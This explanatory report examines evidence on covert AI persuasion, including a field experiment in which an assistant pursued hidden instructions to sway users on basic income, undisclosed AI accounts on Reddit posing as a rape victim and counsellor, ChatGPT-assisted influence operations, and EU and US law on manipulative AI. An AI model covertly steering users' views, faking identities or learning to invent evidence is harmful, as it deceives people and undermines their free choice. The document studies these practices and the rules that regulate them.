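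The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 1,100 enrolled. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary assistant to get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The stealth group of 1,422 got an assistant with a hidden aim, while a control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary one. The other 632 kept the ordinary assistant too, but had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

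The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers picked it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or AI.

Under an extra section of its instructions, headed "Private confidential goals", the stealth assistant was to argue against the user's existing view on basic income. It was to mention basic income in passing and make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only if a suitable subject came up. A second model checked for clumsy insertions, and the software deleted those in the last paragraph of a reply.

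The researchers did not instruct the assistant to say anything false. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive material, but the researchers hid the assistant's purpose from them.

After eight weeks, the stealth group's opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot proposal. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation changed it by 21.

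Even the small stealth effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, and the result is statistically significant because the researchers planned to test only for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

### Why it did so little

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in every participant's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

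We can separate the lack of exposure from the weakness of the message with the formula

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached.

People in the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to see at least one argument for the assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five comes from the weaker effect on people who did see an argument.

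One likely reason is length, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the stealth arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. It was 0.087 when the researchers widened the window to seven days. The effect seems to fade quickly, but this evidence is only suggestive, because users' choice of topics determined who fell into each group.

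The third of the stealth group predicted to offer the most openings for persuasion were no more persuaded than the bottom third, despite having more persuasive conversations on average (1.87 versus 0.78). The researchers based these predictions on each person's earlier conversations.

A smaller test in the same study had a different result. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half got an assistant with a hidden instruction to present social media favourably, and the rest got one told to give a balanced view. The table compares the results with those for basic income, but the comparison is rough because the survey questions were different.

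| Form of persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Stealth arguments on basic income, whole group | 0.034 |
| Stealth arguments on basic income, people reached | 0.068 |
| Hidden slant in a conversation about social media | 0.168 |
| The same slant, three weeks later | 0.101 |
| Open argument about basic income, straight afterwards | 0.36 |

A hidden slant was much more effective when people were already discussing the subject, and over half of the effect remained three weeks later. The more realistic danger seems to be that a biased assistant slants its answers to questions people ask anyway, without needing to steer them towards a topic.

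Covert persuasion may also influence shopping. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. Choosing between two books means giving up less than changing a political opinion does, so the figure is weak evidence about political persuasion.

### What a determined company could do

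The experiment tested a single change to a chatbot's instructions. Nobody trained the assistant on changes in belief, so it was not a text optimiser. The UK AI Security Institute's reward model made small open models about a third more persuasive, and a gain of that size would raise the stealth effect only from 0.034 to about 0.045. Training could have a larger effect if it taught the assistant to find better openings.

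A company could also tell its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group rated the assistant slightly higher for bias and for trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because neither the stealth group's trust in the platform nor their use of it detectably fell, though the weekly payments may have kept them using it.

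Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to keep talking, the home page promoted economic topics, and opinions about basic income are not very firmly held. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But four weeks is a short time to build trust, and people who know they are in a study may be wary. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but cancelled it because the first result was so small.

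Hidden instructions also leave traces in what a chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could send a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and look for a political shift in its answers. Such an audit would be harder if the slant depended on each user's existing views, as it did here, because auditors would have to pose as people with different opinions.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

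Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further in hiding what they were doing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they had AI-controlled accounts post more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers did not tell the forum's members or moderators that software was writing the comments. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reports that the comments were better than people's at changing minds.

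According to the researchers' draft paper, about 3% of ordinary human comments earned a delta. A general version of the AI system earned deltas for 17% of its comments, and a version that tailored comments to the poster's age, sex, location and politics, as guessed from their posting history, earned them for 18%. As in the Institute's experiments, personal information added very little. A third version was the closest to a text optimiser, because the researchers had trained it to imitate comments that had earned deltas. It did worst of the three, at 9%. Training the Institute's chatbots to imitate successful conversations also did little to make them more persuasive.

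According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. They also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

These invented lives make the result hard to interpret. Readers have good reason to give weight to first-hand experience, so part of the success may have come from false testimony rather than better arguments. The comparison group was also weak because it included every hurried reply from forum members. In addition, people who post on r/changemyview have asked others to change their minds. A delta records that a comment affected the person's view at the time, but it doesn't show whether they still agreed a month later.

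Linch thinks the lies made the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. That seems right if the question is how much harm a dishonest operator could do. But a person willing to invent a biography might be just as persuasive, and the study had no group of human liars to compare with the AI.

Merely passing as human may not have made the Reddit accounts much more persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It introduced itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the difference in persuasion was 0.00 on a five-point scale (standard error 0.033). If deception did help the Reddit accounts, it was more likely because of the particular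 people they pretended to be.

The forum's moderators objected when they learned of the experiment. Members had not consented to it, the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the accounts had profiled people who came to discuss sensitive subjects. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, that they had reviewed each comment before posting it, and that a university ethics committee had assessed the project. The moderators filed a complaint, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so others cannot properly check the figures.

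### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

Most of what the public knows about AI in real influence campaigns comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI publishes reports on the accounts it bans, and the 2026 reports describe several operations that used AI for some of their writing.

Of these campaigns, a Russian one seems to have reached the smallest audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably. Investigators first noticed the campaign through AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI's report describes the use of AI to produce promotional material,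 not to learn from readers.

A second Russian operation had more success. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls it "Dark Clark". Its operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person, Mia Clark. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These local hires wrote much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, among other things.

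Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, making it the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. The rating comes from the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond an operation's own accounts, not whether anyone believed it.

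AI's part in this success is unclear. OpenAI mostly saw the operators using ChatGPT to write reports on the operation's activities to an unknown superior, and usually did not see them creating campaign material with it. Writing such reports is different from feeding readers' responses into a model that rewrites the text. People reporting to a superior also have reason to exaggerate, so the operators' claims of success need outside confirmation.

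The Iranian operation in the same report, "Bogus Bylines", used AI more directly for persuasion. It posted comments in bulk and offered articles to news outlets under the names of invented journalists, placing almost 100 articles. That count measures what editors accepted, not how many people read the articles or changed their minds. Editors are also an audience, and an operator could learn from their rejections which pitches work, but the published accounts do not describe anyone doing this systematically.

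Covert persuasion need not involve a false claim. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts probably run from China that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI calls this an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. Its objection is to the hidden authorship, since an American could have posted the same opinion openly. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it depends on data centres, so independent evidence of the campaign's importance would be useful.

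Leaked internal papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, come closest to describing a text optimiser for propaganda. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described the papers in August 2025. According to them, GoLaxy's software gathered social media data, built profiles of individuals, and generated posts for fake accounts that could adapt to their targets. The company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or profiling people psychologically. The papers describe what the system was meant to do, but there is no public measurement of how many people it reached or whether its wording improved with feedback.

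Producing messages in bulk is the better-documented use, and it can still cause harm by making a false message seem more widely believed, as in the AIPasta experiment.

### How few people agree to talk

Chen and colleagues tried to find out how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. An earlier advertisement that offered no payment cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message.

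A political campaign that used AI chatbots to text with voters reported a similar problem in 2026, according to Tadepalli. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people targeted.

People seldom bring up politics with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

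Elections can be a tiny part of what people discuss with chatbots even when a sizeable minority of voters ask about them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found in a British survey that as many as 32% of chatbot users, and 13% of all eligible voters, had used AI to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. These figures are easier to reconcile with the American one because they count people rather than conversations. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and each has a 0.51% chance of being about the election, the chance of at least one is about 10%.

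A biased assistant could reach those voters without any advertising. In randomised trials from the same study, conversations with AI improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. That is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but the benefit depends on the assistant having no hidden aim.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter through a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of finding people willing to talk, compared with $100 through conventional video advertising. Simon cites the estimate as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory.

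The ranking depends on unequal assumptions about video advertisements and chatbots. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life, where people are not paying close attention. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for video advertisements but assumed that the whole effect would survive for chatbots.

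Their calculation for advertising was

cost per vote = cost per view / (effect in the experiment × share that survives).

At $0.05 per view, with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points and a survival rate of 1%, the cost per person persuaded is $0.05/(0.05 × 0.01) = $100. With the median expert's survival rate of 14%, it is about $7, which makes conventional advertising far cheaper than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation. Their point about scale is stronger. If half of American adults saw the paid advertisement and responded at the same rate, it would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is not much for a national campaign, but it could decide a close state if enough of the votes were cast there.

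A text optimiser avoids part of this problem, because an advertisement or a post appears in front of people who did not ask for it and takes seconds to read. Its effect would still be smaller than in an experiment, because people are less attentive in ordinary use. A 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by about 6 points in the Institute's experiments. If 14% of that survived in ordinary use, the effect would be a little under 1 point, and the experts' full range of estimates gives 0.06 to 3.7 points. The experts were judging video advertisements, so these figures are only a rough guide for text. AdLlama's gain in clicks needs no such adjustment, because Meta measured it on real Facebook users.

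### Why laboratory effects are hard to find elsewhere

Tadepalli mainly uses the 2026 midterms to test whether AI persuasion works in practice. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who spent about 90% of it, lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican advertising had won over voters late in the campaign, one would expect the polls to have underestimated Republicans instead.

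This is evidence against a very large effect, but a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point change in either direction, and the campaigns did not choose at random where to advertise. Using AI to generate an advertisement also differs from optimising its wording, because an advertiser can make a cheap AI video without measuring whether it changes anyone's mind.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations is weaker. It comes from OpenAI's first report on the subject, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Dark Clark's Category 5 rating, announced about six weeks before Tadepalli's essay, shows that an operation using AI can spread much further, but not that AI-written text persuaded people, because the operators and their unwitting employees did much of the work by other means.

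Simon explains the gap by saying that it is easy to make a message persuasive, harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. The field experiment supports the last two points. Its assistant failed to reach 40% of the people it was meant to persuade and had little effect on the rest.

Other sceptics doubt that persuasion can improve much. Huxiu's commentary reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan thinks people tend to overestimate the influence of each new medium. It also reports that Robb Willer, a sociologist at Stanford, thinks persuasion may already be closer to its maximum than its minimum, because people have studied it for thousands of years. If so, an AI system could be 50% more persuasive than a person and still be unable to change anyone's mind at will. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments,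 and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

Published cases of covert persuasion may not be a fair sample, because successful operations are hard to detect. Investigators find the operations that make mistakes, and OpenAI can study only those that use its own models. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately would not appear in its reports. But the absence of reported successes is not evidence of hidden ones, since we would also see no reports if covert persuasion hardly ever worked.

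Another reply is that small effects matter when they reach enough people. Suppose a quarter of voters use one company's assistant, and it moves 1% of them from one side of a ballot proposal to the other, as in the researchers' estimate for basic income. Overall support would rise by 0.25 percentage points, and the margin would change by half a point. Very few elections are that close, but some are, and changing the assistant's instructions would cost the company almost nothing.

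However, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Most advertisers would not pay much for a result like that. A company that already runs the assistant could still try this kind of persuasion and use its conversation logs to learn which openings and arguments worked. The field experiment did not test an assistant that learns this way.

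## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It could apply to a text optimiser, even one that learned to mislead readers without anyone intending it to. But its conditions are hard to meet, and most commercial and political uses of these tools probably fall outside it. Other EU laws cover some of what it leaves out.

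### The conditions

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Nobody may market, supply or use an AI system that

- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour,
- by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
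- so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided,
- in a way that causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

All of these conditions must hold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because, it argues, violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

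A text optimiser easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions or content. The ban applies to the developer and to any organisation using the tool, including those outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but an open-source licence does not exempt a system that breaks the ban. Someone who used Adobe's published code to spread a dangerous lie could therefore be liable.

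The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign intelligence service running an influence campaign in Europe might try to claim this exemption, but it would more likely ignore the law.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive wording

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and speech hidden under other sounds. A text optimiser does not fit this category well, because readers can see every word of an advertisement. The Commission also mentions influence whose workings or effects people are unaware of, but if that were enough, every well-tested headline would be subliminal, since hardly anyone knows which word made them click. Misdirection, another of the Commission's examples, is a closer fit. A leaflet can use a cheerful opening to draw readers' attention away from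 a side effect mentioned further down.

Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. Deceptive techniques undermine people's free choice by presenting false or misleading information in ways that deceive them or are meant to.

Neither category requires that a human intended the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn deceptive techniques, for example through reinforcement learning, simply because they improve its performance. The Old Bailey prosecutor learned to invent evidence this way.

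An exception to the ban may cover a system that incidentally produces false statements if its provider warned users, built in safeguards, and did not intend it for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The walking reminder that changed "may help" to "helps" is a borderline case. One such change looks like an accident, but if the tool's records show that it repeatedly drops "may" because the score rises, the change looks more like a learned technique. The exception also might not apply because the reminder is about health.

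The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, such persuasion is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves, and it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Under *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble, common advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with the law. The Commission also expects people using AI to persuade lawfully to explain the system's aims and how it works, which hardly any advertisement does. Leaving out that explanation would not by itself make an advertisement illegal, because the ban's other conditions would also have to be met.

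### Proving distortion and harm

The ban applies only if the effect on behaviour is substantial. To judge this, the European Commission follows EU consumer law, under which an authority considers how an average person would typically react and does not have to show that a particular percentage of people changed their behaviour. Under that law, even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

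It is unclear how this test applies to the small effects of most text optimisers. AdLlama gained about two extra clicks per thousand views, so the new wording affected very few of the people who saw it. A company could argue that the average reader's judgement was intact, but a regulator could reply that the test concerns what the wording is capable of doing. If messages are highly personalised, the regulator can also consider their effect on a particular person.

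Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's criteria include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. A misleading advertisement that costs a hundred people €10,000 each clearly passes this threshold, but one that costs a million people €1 each might not, even though the total loss is €1 million in both cases.

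Tracing harm to a choice of words is harder still. Suppose 5.0% of people who read an accurate article about a herbal remedy stop taking their prescribed medicine, compared with 5.5% of those who read an optimised version. If the new wording never persuaded anyone to keep taking the medicine, the chance that it was responsible in any one case is

(5.5 - 5.0)/5.5 = 9%.

An individual patient could prove little with that. A regulator could compare the two groups but would need about 31,000 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

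The ban covers likely harm to a group, so a regulator does not need to identify a victim. A text optimiser's records could also provide unusually good evidence, because they may contain randomised tests showing that one wording changed readers' responses. But the records usually cover clicks, recall or stated belief, and seldom what readers did afterwards. In the petition experiments, an approach's effect on opinion was almost unrelated to its effect on signing, so a regulator could not assume that a measured change in belief led to a harmful decision.

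The Commission also considers whether the developer or user could have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. A company that had built in an accuracy constraint would have a better defence than one that monitored only the system's score.

### Four uses of one text optimiser

Suppose four customers use the same tool. The verdicts in the table apply the Commission's criteria to these invented cases.

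| Use | Manipulative or deceptive? | Is significant harm likely? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer vaccination leaflet | No, if accurate and complete | No | No |
| Shop advertisement trained on clicks | Only if misleading | Rarely | Almost certainly not |
| False health claim reworded to be remembered | Yes | Depends on the claim | Possibly |
| Covert political campaign | Yes | Unclear | Uncertain |

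The vaccination leaflet becomes a problem if the health service rewards the tool for raising vaccination rates and the tool drops a warning for people with a severe allergy. The leaflet would then mislead by omission, and a few readers could be seriously harmed. A trick that only got people without the allergy vaccinated would probably be legal. In a similar example, the European Commission considers a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking to be outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

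Whether the ban covers the shop advertisement depends more on the product than on the wording. Someone who buys a disappointing lamp has not suffered significant harm, however misleading the text was. The ban might cover an advertisement that led people into ruinous debt. If a lender used AI to aim such advertisements at people in poor neighbourhoods, a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation could apply instead.

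The false health claim is the strongest case for enforcement, but only if the claim is dangerous. The tool might make the same kind of edit to "an evening walk cures insomnia", which would do most readers little harm, as to "this tea replaces insulin", which could kill someone.

In this third case, the defendant could also argue that the AI added nothing deceptive, because a person supplied the lie and the tool only made it more memorable. An authority could answer that the finished text is AI-generated content that presents false information, which the Commission says the ban may cover. The authority would still need evidence that the text was likely to change what patients did, and a memorability score does not show even that they believed it.

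In the political campaign, a hidden sponsor uses fake local residents to post messages tuned to change readers' beliefs. This is clearly deceptive, and an aim to distort behaviour can satisfy the ban's distortion condition even if the measured effect is tiny, as it was for the assistant that secretly argued about basic income. The harm condition is the main obstacle, because a voter who is tricked into backing a different candidate usually suffers no injury or financial loss.

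The Commission writes that broader harms to society may compound physical, psychological and financial harms, which suggests that damage to democracy counts mainly as an addition to those harms. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, similarly notes that political profiling could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. Significant harm would be much easier to show for a campaign that incited violence against a minority.

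### Other EU laws

Consumer law covers many of the commercial cases. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, whether or not the harm is significant. It would apply to an exaggerated shop advertisement, and to the false health claim if a business used it to sell something, but not to a political campaign or an activist who promotes a false cure without selling anything.

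Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system and to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The European Commission (2026) lists an exception for standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar. Changing "may help" to "helps" should not qualify for this exception because it alters the meaning, even though it may look like a grammatical correction.

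Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also label it visibly. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, this applies only if no human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control. The Act also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility for an unlabelled text. A health service whose staff checked the vaccination leaflet would therefore not need to label it. A campaign with invented authors could hardly rely on this exception openly, but it could claim that someone had checked every post, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

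Even a visible label would disclose only that AI was used, not who paid for the message or what they wanted. The chatbot experiments suggest that disclosing a persuasive purpose affects readers more than disclosing the use of AI.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025 and covers sponsorship and targeting. According to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, online political advertisers may target people only with personal data collected directly from them and with their explicit consent. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. They must also disclose that a message is a political advertisement and describe any targeting, including the use of AI.

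Investigators could use the regulation against the hidden sponsor if they could identify it. The regulation does little about optimised wording, since a campaign can legally send the same optimised message to everyone. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, using personal information made messages only slightly more persuasive, so they would keep most of their effect under a ban on personalisation. But targeting also helps a campaign choose whom to contact, and those experiments did not measure that advantage.

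The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, prohibits deceptive interface design, such as a menu that hides the option to cancel. That prohibition would not normally cover the wording of a post. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce risks to society from their services, including deliberate manipulation by networks of accounts. This duty is easier to apply to the covert campaign than the AI Act's ban, because nobody has to prove that a particular message harmed a particular reader. But the duty falls on the platform, and the campaign's operators may face no penalty beyond losing their accounts.

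### What applies in December 2026

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. They neither reworded nor postponed the manipulation ban. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

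The disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company that breaks the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December.

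Authorities have been able to enforce the manipulation ban since August 2025. An earlier article in the same series by the Future of Privacy Forum, written about a year after the ban took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under it or the Act's other bans. Some countries divide enforcement among several authorities. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first enforcement test, so apparently no manipulation case had come before them.

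The lack of cases does not show that companies are obeying the ban. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but people who have been covertly persuaded rarely know it. The tests that could reveal how a tool changed its wording are usually in the developer's private records.

### Deceptive practices in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the EU ban. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, with or without AI. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent or significant harm. Advertisers also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so a company selling a sleep aid could violate the law by changing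 "may help" to "helps" without evidence for the stronger claim.

The same law prohibits unfair practices, and a practice counts as unfair only if it causes substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The advertisement that costs a million people €1 each would therefore be more likely to meet the American test than the European one.

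Political persuasion is largely outside the FTC's reach because it is not commerce. The US Constitution also strongly protects political speech, including a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices concluded that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. American law is therefore easier to use against a shop than the EU ban, but it offers little against a covert political campaign.

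### Free expression and the harm threshold

Applying the EU ban to political messages would raise a serious problem for free expression. Officials would have to decide whether a message was misleading and whether the people who believed it had made a free choice. A government could use that power against its opponents, and *Truthful AI* identifies the same danger in mechanisms for judging machine honesty. The ban's terms are vague enough, and its fines large enough, that a cautious company might stop its tools from helping with honest but emotional appeals.

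The ban's narrow conditions reduce this danger, and people remain free to write the same message themselves. But that freedom also creates a problem, because a dangerous lie does the same damage whether a person or a machine worded it. The best argument for a special rule for AI is scale, since a text optimiser can test thousands of versions and spread the most effective one, which few human writers could do.

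Other critics think the ban protects people too little. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, drew on psychology and behavioural economics to describe three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI systems could use, and proposed changes to make the ban more protective. They wrote before lawmakers adopted the final text. The European Parliament broadened the original proposal, which had covered only subliminal techniques, and added financial harm to the harms covered. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum considers the final text's threshold high and some of its conditions very subjective.

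The ban's threshold seems badly suited to text optimisers, which mostly have small effects on large numbers of people. Lowering it for everyone would make the free-expression problem worse, because the ban would cover a much larger share of ordinary advertising and campaigning. For political messages, rules against hidden sponsors and fake accounts are safer, since officials can enforce them without judging whether an opinion is true or harmful, but they would not stop a politician from publishing an optimised lie under their own name.

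## What AI companies and tool makers do to prevent misuse

A company that supplies a language model or a rewriting tool can refuse a customer without proving that anyone was harmed, so its rules can cover cases that the law misses. The leading developers disagree about how to handle persuasion. In 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks it tests for before releasing a model, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. Both lists concern very large harms, so the safeguards built into a text optimiser matter more when someone asks it to rewrite a false health claim. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards.

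### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the abilities the company measures before it releases a model and the safeguards it must have ready if a model proves dangerous. In the original version, OpenAI tracked four risks, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

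OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

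The company concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but did not explain which ones it fails. The last two are likely candidates. Propagandists were persuading people long before AI, and in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, most of a chatbot's effect on opinions wore off within months. The severity threshold is also very high. If a text optimiser helped someone cheat people out of $1,000 each, the scam would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion of damage.

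OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion outside that framework, through measures including its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The campaigning rule depends on the customer's purpose, not on whether the text is true, so it could stop an honest campaign group from asking for a clearer leaflet. It would not cover a shop that exaggerates what its lamp can do, so a different rule would have to prohibit that.

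Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and OpenAI has given a similar explanation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests could matter for persuasion too, since FAR.AI's retrained version of GPT-4o produced arguments for conspiracy theories and rarely refused a request.

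### Google DeepMind starts tracking manipulation

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it would add harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. It presented the change as a way to apply its research on how AI manipulates people. The company had also developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

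Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to cause large, consistent changes in what people think and do in certain "high stakes contexts", and if severe harm could reasonably result. Only changes that occur while people are interacting with the model count. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects that it may change considerably.

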